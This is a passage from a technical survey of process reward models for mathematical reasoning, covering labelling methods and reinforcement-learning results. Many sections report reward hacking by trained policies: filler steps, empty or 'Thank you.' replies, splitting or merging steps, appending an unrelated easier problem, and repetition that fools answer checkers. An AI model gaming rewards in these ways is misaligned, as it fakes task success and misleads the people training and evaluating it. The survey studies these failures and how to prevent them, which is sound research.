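The method doesn't depend entirely on a judge that is stronger than the PRM. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, the PRM scored 65.1 when trained on labels from step-by-step voting and 61.8 when trained on single judgements, while the judge itself scored 52.2. Rahman and colleagues also used their PRMs as rewards for training a policy, which improved its accuracy but led to reward hacking in some versions.

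### Steps in planning problems

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* takes its labels from problems in which a program can determine the consequences of every step. The problems are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes a puzzle by its possible states, the available actions, and the conditions each action requires. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, and each action counts as one step. With a planner that always finds a shortest solution, the paper sorts every action into one of five categories. Its 11 types of puzzle include Sokoban, in which a robot pushes boxes to target squares. The examples below are illustrative.

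| Category | Example in Sokoban | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Pushing a box into a wall | 0 |
| Dead end | Pushing a box into a corner that isn't its target | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | Walking away from the box and having to return | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | Taking a longer route to the box | 0.75 |
| Optimal | Taking a shortest route | 1 |

A program measures both the validity and the usefulness of each step exactly, so these labels contain no errors of judgement. The lowest label marks a step as invalid, and the other four grade valid steps by how much they help. A PRM trained on these labels therefore learns a mixture of validity and usefulness.

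Pisano and Navigli built the dataset, which contains about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems, using templates to turn the actions into English sentences. They trained PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with and without this data. MR-Ben tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, and it covers several subjects. The third column leaves out its mathematics problems.

| Training data | ProcessBench | MR-Ben without mathematics | Planning problems |
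|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 18.4 | 12.8 | 87.7 |
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Math-Shepherd and planning | 44.0 | 18.4 | 89.5 |
| PRM800K | 60.6 | 27.6 | 40.2 |
| PRM800K and planning | 62.9 | 33.5 | 85.8 |

The first row shows that exact labels by themselves don't transfer to ordinary mathematical text. That PRM was excellent at planning problems but accepted only 9.3% of the sound solutions to GSM8K problems. Adding planning labels to other data helped a lot where the original labels were poor and less where they were good. With PRM800K, the gain came mainly from the easier parts of ProcessBench, and the score on the Omni-MATH part fell slightly. Further training on planning data barely changed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's ProcessBench score, which went from 73.5 to 73.6.

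The mixed training sets were also about twice as large as the ordinary ones. Without a comparison against equally large sets of only mathematical data, it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to the labels being exact. Pisano and Navigli read 100 cases and found that PRMs trained with planning data were better at detecting when a solution had set up the problem wrongly, for example by adding a constraint that wasn't there. They suggest, plausibly, that PRMs learn this from checking the conditions for each action.

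### Steps checked by a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, which much of this research uses, accepts a proof only if each part follows from definitions, assumptions and results already proved. Users typically write proofs as a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. When a tactic fails, Lean reports where in the proof it failed.

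That report can serve as a first-error label. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) used these labels to train a verifier for translations of informal mathematics into Lean. It also trained a second verifier, whose step labels all depended on whether the whole translation compiled. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses no learned PRM. Lean checks each tactic while a model trains to write formal proofs, and the result is the step's reward.

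If Lean accepts a step, the step follows from the formal assumptions. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, so a faulty translation can make a false step look valid or a valid step look false. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction on them gives 3 − 5 = 0. If a solution claims that 3 − 5 = 0 and a translator writes this with natural numbers, Lean will accept it. The true statement a − b + b = a, translated the same way, fails whenever b is larger than a.

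A rejection is also weaker evidence than an acceptance. Informal proofs leave out details, so a person or program must fill them in before Lean can check the step. If the attempt fails, the step may be false, or the attempt may not have been good enough. Similarly, a step can be valid even when no continuation from it reaches the right answer.

Such labels can be used in two ways to train a PRM that reads ordinary text. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the earlier FoVer trains PRMs on formal reasoning labelled by the logic solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle, then tests whether they can judge informal reasoning. *LeanPRM* instead uses labels derived from Lean to train a verifier that reads only natural language, and it covers open-ended proofs, which FoVer doesn't. Training on natural language should reduce the problem seen in the PRM trained only on planning data, but a label may be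 wrong if the sentence doesn't match its formal counterpart.

### Grading a proof as a whole

Proofs have no final answer to check, so the proof itself has to be graded. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model trained to write proofs and to verify them in natural language, without Lean. The verifier learns to identify problems in a proof, and its judgements are then used to train the proof generator. The generator also learns to look for problems in its own work and fix them before finishing.

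A grader can correctly reject a bad proof but cite a fault that isn't there. To prevent this, *DeepSeekMath-V2* adds meta-verification, a second check that examines the grader's criticisms as well as the proof. The paper reports that this greatly reduces invented faults. The check probably helps less with faults the grader misses, because a critique that lists no problems gives it little to examine.

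Training alternates between improving the proof generator and improving the verifier. As the generator improves, it writes proofs that are harder to verify. The system labels these proofs by using more computation for verification, then trains a better verifier on the new labels without further human annotation. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong performance on competition mathematics but acknowledges that significant challenges remain before such systems can solve research-level problems. Competition results also depend on the generator, so they are only indirect evidence that the verifier's judgments are correct.

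For some faults, a grade for the whole proof works better than step labels. For instance, a grader that reads all of the earlier solution, which loses x = 0 by dividing by x, can notice that it never treats that case. Whole-proof grading also avoids having to decide where each step ends and how to label the steps after an error.

A bare grade, like any outcome label, doesn't show which part of the proof to change. A written critique provides much of this information if it names the faulty line, so a grader that writes such critiques is closer to a PRM than one that gives only a grade. A step-by-step check also lets a person inspect one disputed verdict without regrading the entire proof. In a small comparison on ordinary solutions, ScalePRM reports that labels chosen by a vote on the whole solution were nearly as good for training as labels chosen by a vote on each step (66.6 versus 67.5).

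### Who checks the judge?

If a language model labels the steps, its labels need an independent check. If another model does the checking, its judgments need to be checked too. Researchers have three main approaches to this problem, and each solves only part of it.

One way to test a model judge is to have people check a sample of its labels. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with 76% of the judge's labels from single judgements and 89% of those from voting on each step. This is direct evidence, but the sample is small and was labelled by the people who designed the method. Human checking also works only for reasoning that people can follow, which excludes the proofs for which a reliable judge would be most valuable.

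Comparing several judgements takes fewer resources, but it removes only errors that vary from one judgement to the next. The figures above give a rough idea of how many errors recur. If each of the 16 judgements had an independent 76% chance of being right about every step, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, but the actual figure was 89%. Some of the gap may come from mistakes by the human labellers, but much of it probably comes from steps that the judge gets wrong most of the time. With more votes from the same judge, the majority label for those steps would be wrong even more often.

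Different labelling methods are less likely to share errors than repeated runs of one model. GenPRM's filter compares a judge's verdict on a step with the success rate of continuations from that step, and the two can fail for different reasons. Comparing the verdicts of two judges from different developers avoids the need for reference answers, which GenPRM's filter requires, but both judges may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text.

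A formal proof checker verifies the reasoning without relying on a judge's opinion, but someone still has to verify the translation into formal language. This is a big improvement for a complete formal proof, because a person needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. Step labels for an informal proof benefit less, because each step has its own translation. For a 40-step proof, someone must compare 40 formal statements with the original text, and if a language model does this, its judgement again needs checking.

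## Training a policy on step rewards

A PRM that works well for best-of-N selection can still fail as a training reward, because its mistakes do more damage in training. Suppose the PRM badly overrates one solution in 10,000. A user who samples eight solutions has less than a 0.1% chance of getting such a solution. A training run that samples 512 solutions per update will probably produce one within about 20 updates, and the update then makes similar solutions more likely. Later batches contain more of them, so training reinforces them again. Meanwhile, the PRM has to score solutions that look less and less like the ones it was trained on.

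### Early gains over outcome rewards

Uesato and colleagues had found a PRM slightly worse than an ORM as a training reward on grade-school problems. In 2023, Wang and colleagues got a better result with Math-Shepherd, their PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave the policy a PRM reward after every step. They compared this with PPO that gave one ORM reward at the end of the solution, and with rejection sampling, in which they sampled eight solutions per question and fine-tuned the policy on the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt each.

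| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with the ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with the PRM | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Training with the PRM gave better results than training with the ORM in all four comparisons, but the margins were small. With Mistral-7B, the PRM-trained policy solved about 30 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and 85 more of the 5,000 MATH problems. Using the PRM to choose among that policy's solutions raised accuracy further, to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH.

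Setlur and colleagues say that earlier automated PRMs, used as training rewards, gained only 1% to 2% over ORMs. Their method rewards the policy for a correct final answer and also for progress, measured as the change in a separate prover's chance of success. They report that this made training six times as sample-efficient as training on final answers alone. That figure counts the samples used to train the policy, but presumably not the millions of continuations needed to train the reward model.

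They also tried rewarding each step with a strong prover's chance of success after it, instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. A strong prover can solve the problem as easily from a restatement as from the original question, so a restatement gets a high reward even though the change in the prover's chance of success is zero.

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) is meant to keep the reward model from going out of date. It uses the kind of implicit PRM that Yuan and colleagues introduced, which learns from final-answer labels alone. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a loop in which the policy generates several solutions to each problem and PRIME immediately updates the PRM on their final-answer labels. The policy then trains on a combination of step rewards and final-answer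 rewards. If the policy starts using a phrase that the PRM scores too highly, the next batch will contain solutions with that phrase and a wrong answer, and the update should lower their scores. This correction requires a reference answer for every problem.

Comparisons by other groups don't show a clear advantage for PRIME. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report an average of 48.9% over five benchmarks for a PRIME model and 48.3% for a model that they trained only on final answers. Rahman and colleagues report averages over six benchmarks of 43.6% for PRIME and 43.9% for final-answer training. The models also differ in their training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the step rewards.

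### Why summed step rewards encourage filler

Reinforcement learning has to decide how much credit each step gets for what follows it. Usually a step's credit is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. If $r_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$ of an $n$-step solution, the credit is

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n,$$

often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Summing step scores can reward a policy for adding steps that don't help solve the problem. Suppose a policy writes twelve filler steps, such as "Let us think carefully about the problem", and the PRM gives each 0.9 because it detects no errors. These steps earn 10.8 in total, while five steps that solve the problem earn only 4.5 at the same score per step, so training will favour the filler.

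The problem remains even when false steps get negative scores. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the policy wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six solution steps, four of which the PRM scored negatively. The scores in the second column are calculated from the summed credits that Cheng and colleagues report, and the last column uses their alternative, explained below.

| Step | PRM score | Summed credit | Minimum-based credit |
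|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed credit, training makes the thinking steps more likely and all the solution steps less likely. The policy can raise its reward by continuing to think and never attempting a solution, and it did so in training.

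### The minimum rule

Cheng and colleagues propose a method called PURE, in which the worst step determines the credit. They took the idea from best-of-N, where researchers often score a solution by its lowest step score. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

In the example, step 7 has the lowest score, so steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70. Steps 1 to 6 get the same value as step 7 because they led to it, while steps 8 and 9 don't because they came after it.

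In practice, they use a smoother version that needs only a small change to existing software. It replaces each score with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

and then sums as usual. The fraction gives low scores more weight, and as the constant $T$ approaches zero, the result approaches the exact minimum rule. The last column of the table uses $T = 1$. Every step becomes less likely, and the largest reduction falls on step 5, the first one to which the PRM gave a negative score.

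Under the minimum rule, a response's reward is its lowest step score, so twelve filler steps and a five-step solution both earn 0.9 if every step scores 0.9. Adding filler no longer raises the reward, but the solution still earns no more than the filler.

With summed rewards, the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, collapsed at its 25th update. By the 80th update, its average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%. With the minimum rule, training remained stable for more than 200 updates.

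It is less clear why Wang and colleagues avoided such a collapse in 2023, since they describe their method as PPO with a reward after each step and mention no special rule for assigning credit. One possible reason is that they set a higher penalty for moving away from the starting model (0.04, compared with 0.001 in PURE) and used a lower learning rate. Both limit how much the policy changes, which makes it less likely to learn to produce outputs that the PRM overrates.

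### What PURE gained, and for how long

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. The first policy's rewards came from the PRM alone, the second's from final answers alone, and the third's from the PRM, with final answers added for a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Final answers only | PRM and 10% final answers |
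|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone did about as well as final answers alone, and the combination did best. Training with the PRM also took about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

The paper's headline result, an average of 53.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. The model scored 82.5% on AMC23 when trained with the combined reward and 60.0% when trained on final answers alone, a difference of nine problems. Without AMC23, its averages are 46.0% and 45.3%, so most of the gain disappears. The other two policies still gain more than three points without AMC23, so the combined reward probably does help, but by less than the headline result suggests.

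Cheng and colleagues report results for the best checkpoint of each policy, including those trained only on PRM rewards. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM-only run failed at training step 270, with the PRM's score rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Reward hacking occurred in all their PRM-only experiments, and they call it inevitable with this kind of PRM. Someone without reference answers would see only the rising score and would have difficulty knowing when to stop training.

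### Empty answers and single steps

Near the end of these runs, the policy replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and the PRM scored these replies highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a PRM scores each step without access to later steps. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error and would be harmless as the first step of a solution, so the high score is unreasonable only because no other steps follow.

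Gadetsky and colleagues reproduced this failure when they trained policies with the minimum rule, using both their unsupervised PRM and a supervised PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. With the supervised PRM, every policy they tried ended up writing empty or extremely short replies. That PRM gave a reward of about 0.65 to a reply of only two line breaks.

Their unsupervised PRM was less prone to reward hacking than the supervised PRM. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies trained to the end without it. For Qwen2.5-7B, hacking began around training step 100 instead of about step 30, and it was milder. When asked for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, the policy correctly wrote that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, then stopped without giving the sum.

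That step is valid, so a PRM that judged validity perfectly would also give it full marks. This kind of reward hacking can happen without a PRM error because a solution can consist entirely of valid steps without solving the problem, and a reward for validity alone doesn't penalise stopping early.

To find out why the unsupervised PRM was more robust, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM in the ordinary supervised way, but on the unsupervised PRM's labels instead of human ones. The policy trained with this PRM didn't go back to giving empty replies, but wrote its entire solution as one long step. The difference in robustness therefore seems to come mainly from the labels rather than the training method, though they haven't established which feature of the labels matters.

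A policy that writes its whole solution as one step can still reach a right answer, but this removes most of the benefit of a PRM. The PRM can then only score the solution as a whole and can't show where an error is.

Cheng and colleagues got single-step solutions for another reason. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem, so that the policy learns from how much better or worse a solution is than usual. Cheng and colleagues first subtracted a baseline at every step. If two solutions each have a total reward of 0.9 and the baseline is 0.3 per step, a five-step solution ends up with −0.6 and a one-step solution with 0.6. The policy therefore learned to write the whole solution as one very long step. They fixed this by calculating the baseline per token instead.

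### Inflated step counts and borrowed problems

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRMs that write out their verdicts, and tried several ways of turning those verdicts into a reward. In one version, 60% of the reward came from the PRM's verdict on the whole solution and 40% from the share of steps judged correct. If one of a solution's five steps is false, the step part of the reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy splits the four correct steps into sixteen and leaves the false step in place, this part rises to 0.4 × 16/17, or about 0.38.

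The policy learned to split its solution steps into smaller ones. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80, but took 39 by training step 270 because it broke simple additions into several calculations.

Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting its whole solution into a single step. A sound ten-step solution earned 0.1 per step, so its later parts collected little credit. The same text written as one step earned the full reward of 1 throughout.

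The policy decides where its steps begin and end, so when the reward depends on the number of steps, it can split or merge them to raise its reward without improving its mathematics. Rahman and colleagues mention penalizing the number of steps as a remedy, but the penalty has to be strong enough to prevent splitting without encouraging the policy to merge everything into one step.

A third kind of reward hacking affected even rewards based only on the verdict for the whole solution. After failing to solve the problem, the policy added an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it failed a question about the length of a walk, then added a matrix multiplication and solved it correctly. It received a reward of 1 because the PRM evaluated the added problem instead. With both kinds of PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems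 fell to nearly zero. With an ORM, the same thing happened at about training step 400.

The remedy was to reward a solution only if it had exactly one marked answer section and one boxed answer, with nothing after the answer. A program can enforce such formatting rules reliably, but someone has to notice each new trick before writing a rule against it.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on PRM scores received scores above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%.

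### Training without reference answers

Once the formatting rules were in place, Rahman and colleagues got better results from PRM rewards than from final-answer rewards. They trained every policy with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average for other solutions to the same problem. The first column below gives average accuracy over six benchmarks when the policy writes its most likely solution. The second gives the average over 16 sampled solutions per problem, calculated from their reported scores for each benchmark.

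| Training | Most likely solution | 16 sampled solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Final answers | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| PRM that writes only verdicts | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| PRM that also writes analyses | 47.4 | 45.2 |

Rewards from the PRM that wrote analyses beat rewards based on final answers by more than three points on both measures. Rewards from the PRM that wrote only verdicts did about as well as final-answer rewards on the first measure and slightly worse on the second.

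This order is surprising because the PRM with written analyses was the weaker of the two on ProcessBench. Accuracy at finding the first error evidently doesn't determine how useful a PRM is for training. *ProcessBench* uses solutions by other models, whereas here the PRM scores solutions from a policy that changes in response to those scores.

This reward is the PRM's single Yes or No for the whole solution, so the gain over final-answer rewards isn't direct evidence for step rewards either. The steps affect the reward only because the PRM works through them before it outputs Yes or No. The PRM and the model that labelled its training data were also both larger than the policy, so some of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from larger models.

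Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy for agreeing with the majority answer among its own 16 solutions. At first this worked about as well as final-answer training, but it collapsed after 150 training steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The policy at least can't change a separate, fixed PRM.

Gadetsky and colleagues also compared their PRMs with final-answer training. The table shows their reported accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks. An asterisk means they tested the last version saved before reward hacking began.

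| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| Supervised PRM | collapsed | collapsed | 45.8* |
| Supervised PRM and 10% final answers | 47.2* | collapsed | 46.5* |
| Unsupervised PRM | 48.6* | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| Unsupervised PRM and 10% final answers | 48.2* | 54.1 | 47.2 |

Training with rewards from the unsupervised PRM gave slightly higher accuracy than training with final-answer rewards for the two larger policies, and about four points higher for the smallest. The unsupervised PRM's robustness may matter more than the extra accuracy, because training with a supervised PRM can collapse before anyone saves a usable version of the policy.

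### Do final answers prevent reward hacking?

In PURE, reference answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems seemed enough to prevent reward hacking, and training was about as stable as with answers for all of them. Gadetsky and colleagues used the same method, software and share of answers, but their supervised PRM still collapsed with all three policies. With the smallest policy, it collapsed even earlier than it had without the answers.

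A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the PRM gives an empty reply 0.65 and a typical honest solution 0.5, and that 60% of honest solutions are right. A right answer adds 1, but only on the tenth of the problems that have answers to check against, so the honest solution gains 0.06 on average. Its reward is then 0.56, still below the empty reply's 0.65. If a quarter of the problems had answers, the two would be equal. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that answers for more problems or different weights might help, but they haven't tested this.

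Both the size of the PRM's mistakes and the number of answers therefore matter. The two studies trained their PRMs from different base models, and Cheng and colleagues' PRM may have given empty replies a smaller advantage.

A policy can also exploit final-answer checks. In a further PURE experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores and kept the final answers for a tenth of the problems. At training step 361, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The PRM didn't penalize the repetition either, because its training data contained no such text. The researchers tried to detect repetitive solutions and give them no reward, but the policy learned forms of repetition that their test missed.

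A training method can credit a step only where the two rewards agree, instead of adding them. If a solution fails because of one false step among ten, an ordinary whole-solution reward makes all ten steps less likely. Rahman and colleagues tried a method called selective advantage, which penalises only the false step. In a successful solution, it credits only the steps that the PRM judged correct. This method averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the whole-solution reward. Two of these benchmarks have just 30 problems each, so the difference is weak evidence that the method is better. Without a penalty on the number of steps, it also led the policy to write longer and longer solutions, in which the PRM detected few errors.

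Rahman and colleagues took both verdicts from the PRM. The same rule could instead use a reference answer to judge the whole solution, which would prevent the policy from earning credit for a convincing wrong answer. But the PRM would still determine which steps get credit.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules instead

DeepSeek used no neural reward model, either outcome or process, on reasoning tasks when it trained the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model earned one reward for a correct answer, which a program checked against a reference in mathematics and with a set of tests in programming. It earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding neural reward models were that they are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and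 complicates training.

DeepSeek had also tried PRMs early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

With these rules as rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained only by reinforcement learning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students. During training, its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although no reward scored individual steps. This is strong evidence that a capable starting model can improve greatly without step labels. The results include no comparison with a good PRM, so they don't show whether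 one would have helped further.

The scale of the training helps explain DeepSeek's caution. PURE and DeepSeek-R1-Zero both used 512 solutions per training step. PURE's PRM-only run failed after 270 training steps, or about 140,000 solutions, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero ran for 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million solutions. A reward model that is good enough for a short experiment may be useless for a run almost 40 times as long.

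DeepSeek still used learned rewards for general tasks, where no program can check the result, and trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The safety model's input included the reasoning as well as the final response, so harmful-looking reasoning could reduce the reward, but no model scored the correctness of each reasoning step.

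DeepSeek's reasons against using PRMs are still persuasive for problems with reference answers. Comparing a response with a known answer takes little compute, and an empty reply or an unrelated problem can't pass the check, provided the program reads the right answer. The case for a learned reward is stronger where no reference answer exists. DeepSeek's later work on proofs, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, uses a learned verifier despite the need for retraining, which had counted against PRMs in the earlier project.

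These two papers describe one company's choices in 2025. They don't show how developers of the leading 2026 models reward intermediate steps. A model's accuracy can't show this either, because policies have improved under both kinds of reward.

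## Reasoning whose steps are hard to label

Most of the labels described so far assume that a solution moves forward in clear steps and that a person or program can tell whether each step is right. Newer reasoning models often try an approach, abandon it and start again, which doesn't fit this pattern. In other solutions, the fault isn't in any one line, or the mathematics is so specialised that only a few people can check it.

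### Solutions that correct themselves

Suppose a policy solves 12 × 15 − 30 as shown below. The numbers are invented, but the scores are typical of a PRM trained on first-error labels. The continuations come from a policy that sometimes rechecks its work.

| Step | Text | PRM score | Continuations that reach 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 15 is 12 × 10 plus 12 × 5 | 0.98 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | 12 × 10 = 120 | 0.98 | 8 of 8 |
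| 3 | 12 × 5 = 70, so 12 × 15 = 190 | 0.05 | 3 of 8 |
| 4 | 190 − 30 = 160 | 0.40 | 2 of 8 |
| 5 | Wait, 12 × 5 is 60, so 12 × 15 = 180 | 0.90 | 8 of 8 |
| 6 | 180 − 30 = 150 | 0.95 | 8 of 8 |

First-error labeling marks step 3 as the first error and leaves steps 4 to 6 unlabeled. The product of the PRM's scores is about 0.02, and it couldn't exceed 0.05 even if the PRM scored the correction at 1. A six-step solution with a wrong answer would get 0.26 if the PRM scored every step at 0.8, so best-of-N would choose that solution instead. The hard Monte Carlo labels miss the error because at least one continuation succeeds from every step, so all six steps count as correct. The soft labels drop to 0.38 and 0.25 and then return to 1.

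The first-error label identifies where the policy first went wrong. None of these labels provides the verdict on steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 needed to judge whether the final argument holds, since the answer depends only on those steps.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how existing PRMs handle such solutions. They built one set of solutions without errors and another in which the policy made a mistake and corrected it. The table shows how often each PRM judged the solutions correct.

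| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 79% | 27% |

Every solution in both sets has the right answer, so a PRM that accepted everything would score 100%. The test therefore shows that these PRMs reject many corrected solutions, but it doesn't show that the most lenient one recognizes corrections. The Math-Shepherd result is surprising at first, because hard Monte Carlo labels count a wrong step as correct if any continuation fixes the error. But the completer used to label that dataset was a small model from 2023, which probably seldom corrected itself.

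Yang and colleagues then extended the labels past the first error. Under their rules, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is incorrect, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. In the example, steps 3 and 4 are incorrect and steps 5 and 6 are correct. The label for step 4 is partly a convention, since 190 − 30 is 160, but it lets the PRM learn from a step that first-error labeling leaves unlabeled.

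The researchers had a reasoning model apply these rules to long solutions, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on about 1.7 million samples. They tested the PRM on the steps of 800 long solutions and had it choose among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems.

| PRM | Share of the steps it passed that were correct | Share of correct steps it passed | Best-of-64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRM800K | 64.0% | 96.3% | 71.2% |
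| Trained on Math-Shepherd's data | 61.3% | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.4% | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93.6% | 35.1% | 75.4% |
| Trained with the two new rules | 85.0% | 80.6% | 81.6% |

The first three PRMs passed nearly every correct step, but more than a third of the steps they passed were wrong. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected about two-thirds of the correct steps. Only the new PRM did reasonably well on both measures. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the people and the model that labelled the test presumably followed the same two rules. On AIME 2024, the new PRM and the original Math-Shepherd PRM each got eight of the 30 problems right.

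Monte Carlo labels also become less consistent as solutions get longer. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two different completers, the hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps overall, and on fewer in longer solutions. Labelling about a million steps this way took roughly 23,000 GPU hours. For the same solutions, reward models trained on the judge's labels reached 78.6% accuracy in best-of-64, compared with 76.0% for those trained on Monte Carlo labels, a difference of 13 problems.

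Other methods change what the PRM sees or what the label refers to. GPRM reads the later steps too, whereas a PRM that reads from left to right has to score step 3 before it sees step 5. The judge that Xie and colleagues added to Monte Carlo labelling would count the three successful continuations from step 3 as failures, since each must have revised that step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* outlines a more thorough solution, which treats the reasoning as a graph and links each step to the steps it relies on. A step is wrong if it is false or doesn't follow from those steps. In the example, step 5 relies on steps 1 and 2, so a labeller could approve the chain 1, 2, 5, 6 and still mark step 3 as wrong. The proposal is only conceptual, and someone would have to work out the links before labelling anything.

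It is unclear how much of a long solution consists of real corrections. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that what reasoning models write after first reaching a candidate answer mostly confirms that answer instead of changing it. Such steps are valid but contribute little, so a labeller may find it harder to decide whether to reward them than whether they are valid. The analysis doesn't cover corrections made before the first candidate answer, as the one in step 5 would have been if step 4 hadn't already given an answer.

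First errors still matter in models that can correct themselves. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, found that a mistake in the first step can substantially damage the reasoning that follows. They used a reward model to keep only promising first steps, which cut computation by up to 70% without reducing accuracy. So a first-error label is useful for predicting failure, even when it is a poor measure of the finished solution.

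### Where a step begins and ends

If the policy had written steps 3 to 5 of the example as one paragraph, that paragraph would contain a false statement and its retraction. A labeller could mark it wrong because it includes an error, or right because it ends with the correct product. If the PRM gave it 0.90, the product of the step scores for the whole solution would rise from 0.02 to 0.82, although the mathematics would be the same.

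Splitting a step causes other difficulties. If step 3 is split into "12 × 5 = 70" and "so 12 × 15 = 190", the second part is a correct addition that uses a wrong number. The split also increases the number of steps from six to seven, which makes a test that requires the exact position of the first error slightly harder to pass by guessing.

For Monte Carlo labels, step boundaries only determine where to sample continuations. Merging steps doesn't change the policy's chance of success at any point in the text, but points inside the merged step no longer get a label. With steps 3 to 5 merged, the remaining points all have eight successful continuations, so even the soft labels don't reveal the mistake.

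This difference may explain a disagreement about how to cut solutions into steps. Luo and colleagues cut solutions into pieces of similar length, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, and argued that this was harmless. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues argue in their survey, without measuring the effect, that awkward cuts make PRMs penalise valid partial steps. Luo and colleagues' position is reasonable for Monte Carlo labels, because a continuation can finish the sentence. But half a sentence, such as "so the only solutions are", is neither true nor false, so nobody can label it valid or invalid. A direct test would divide the same solutions in several ways and compare the labels and scores.

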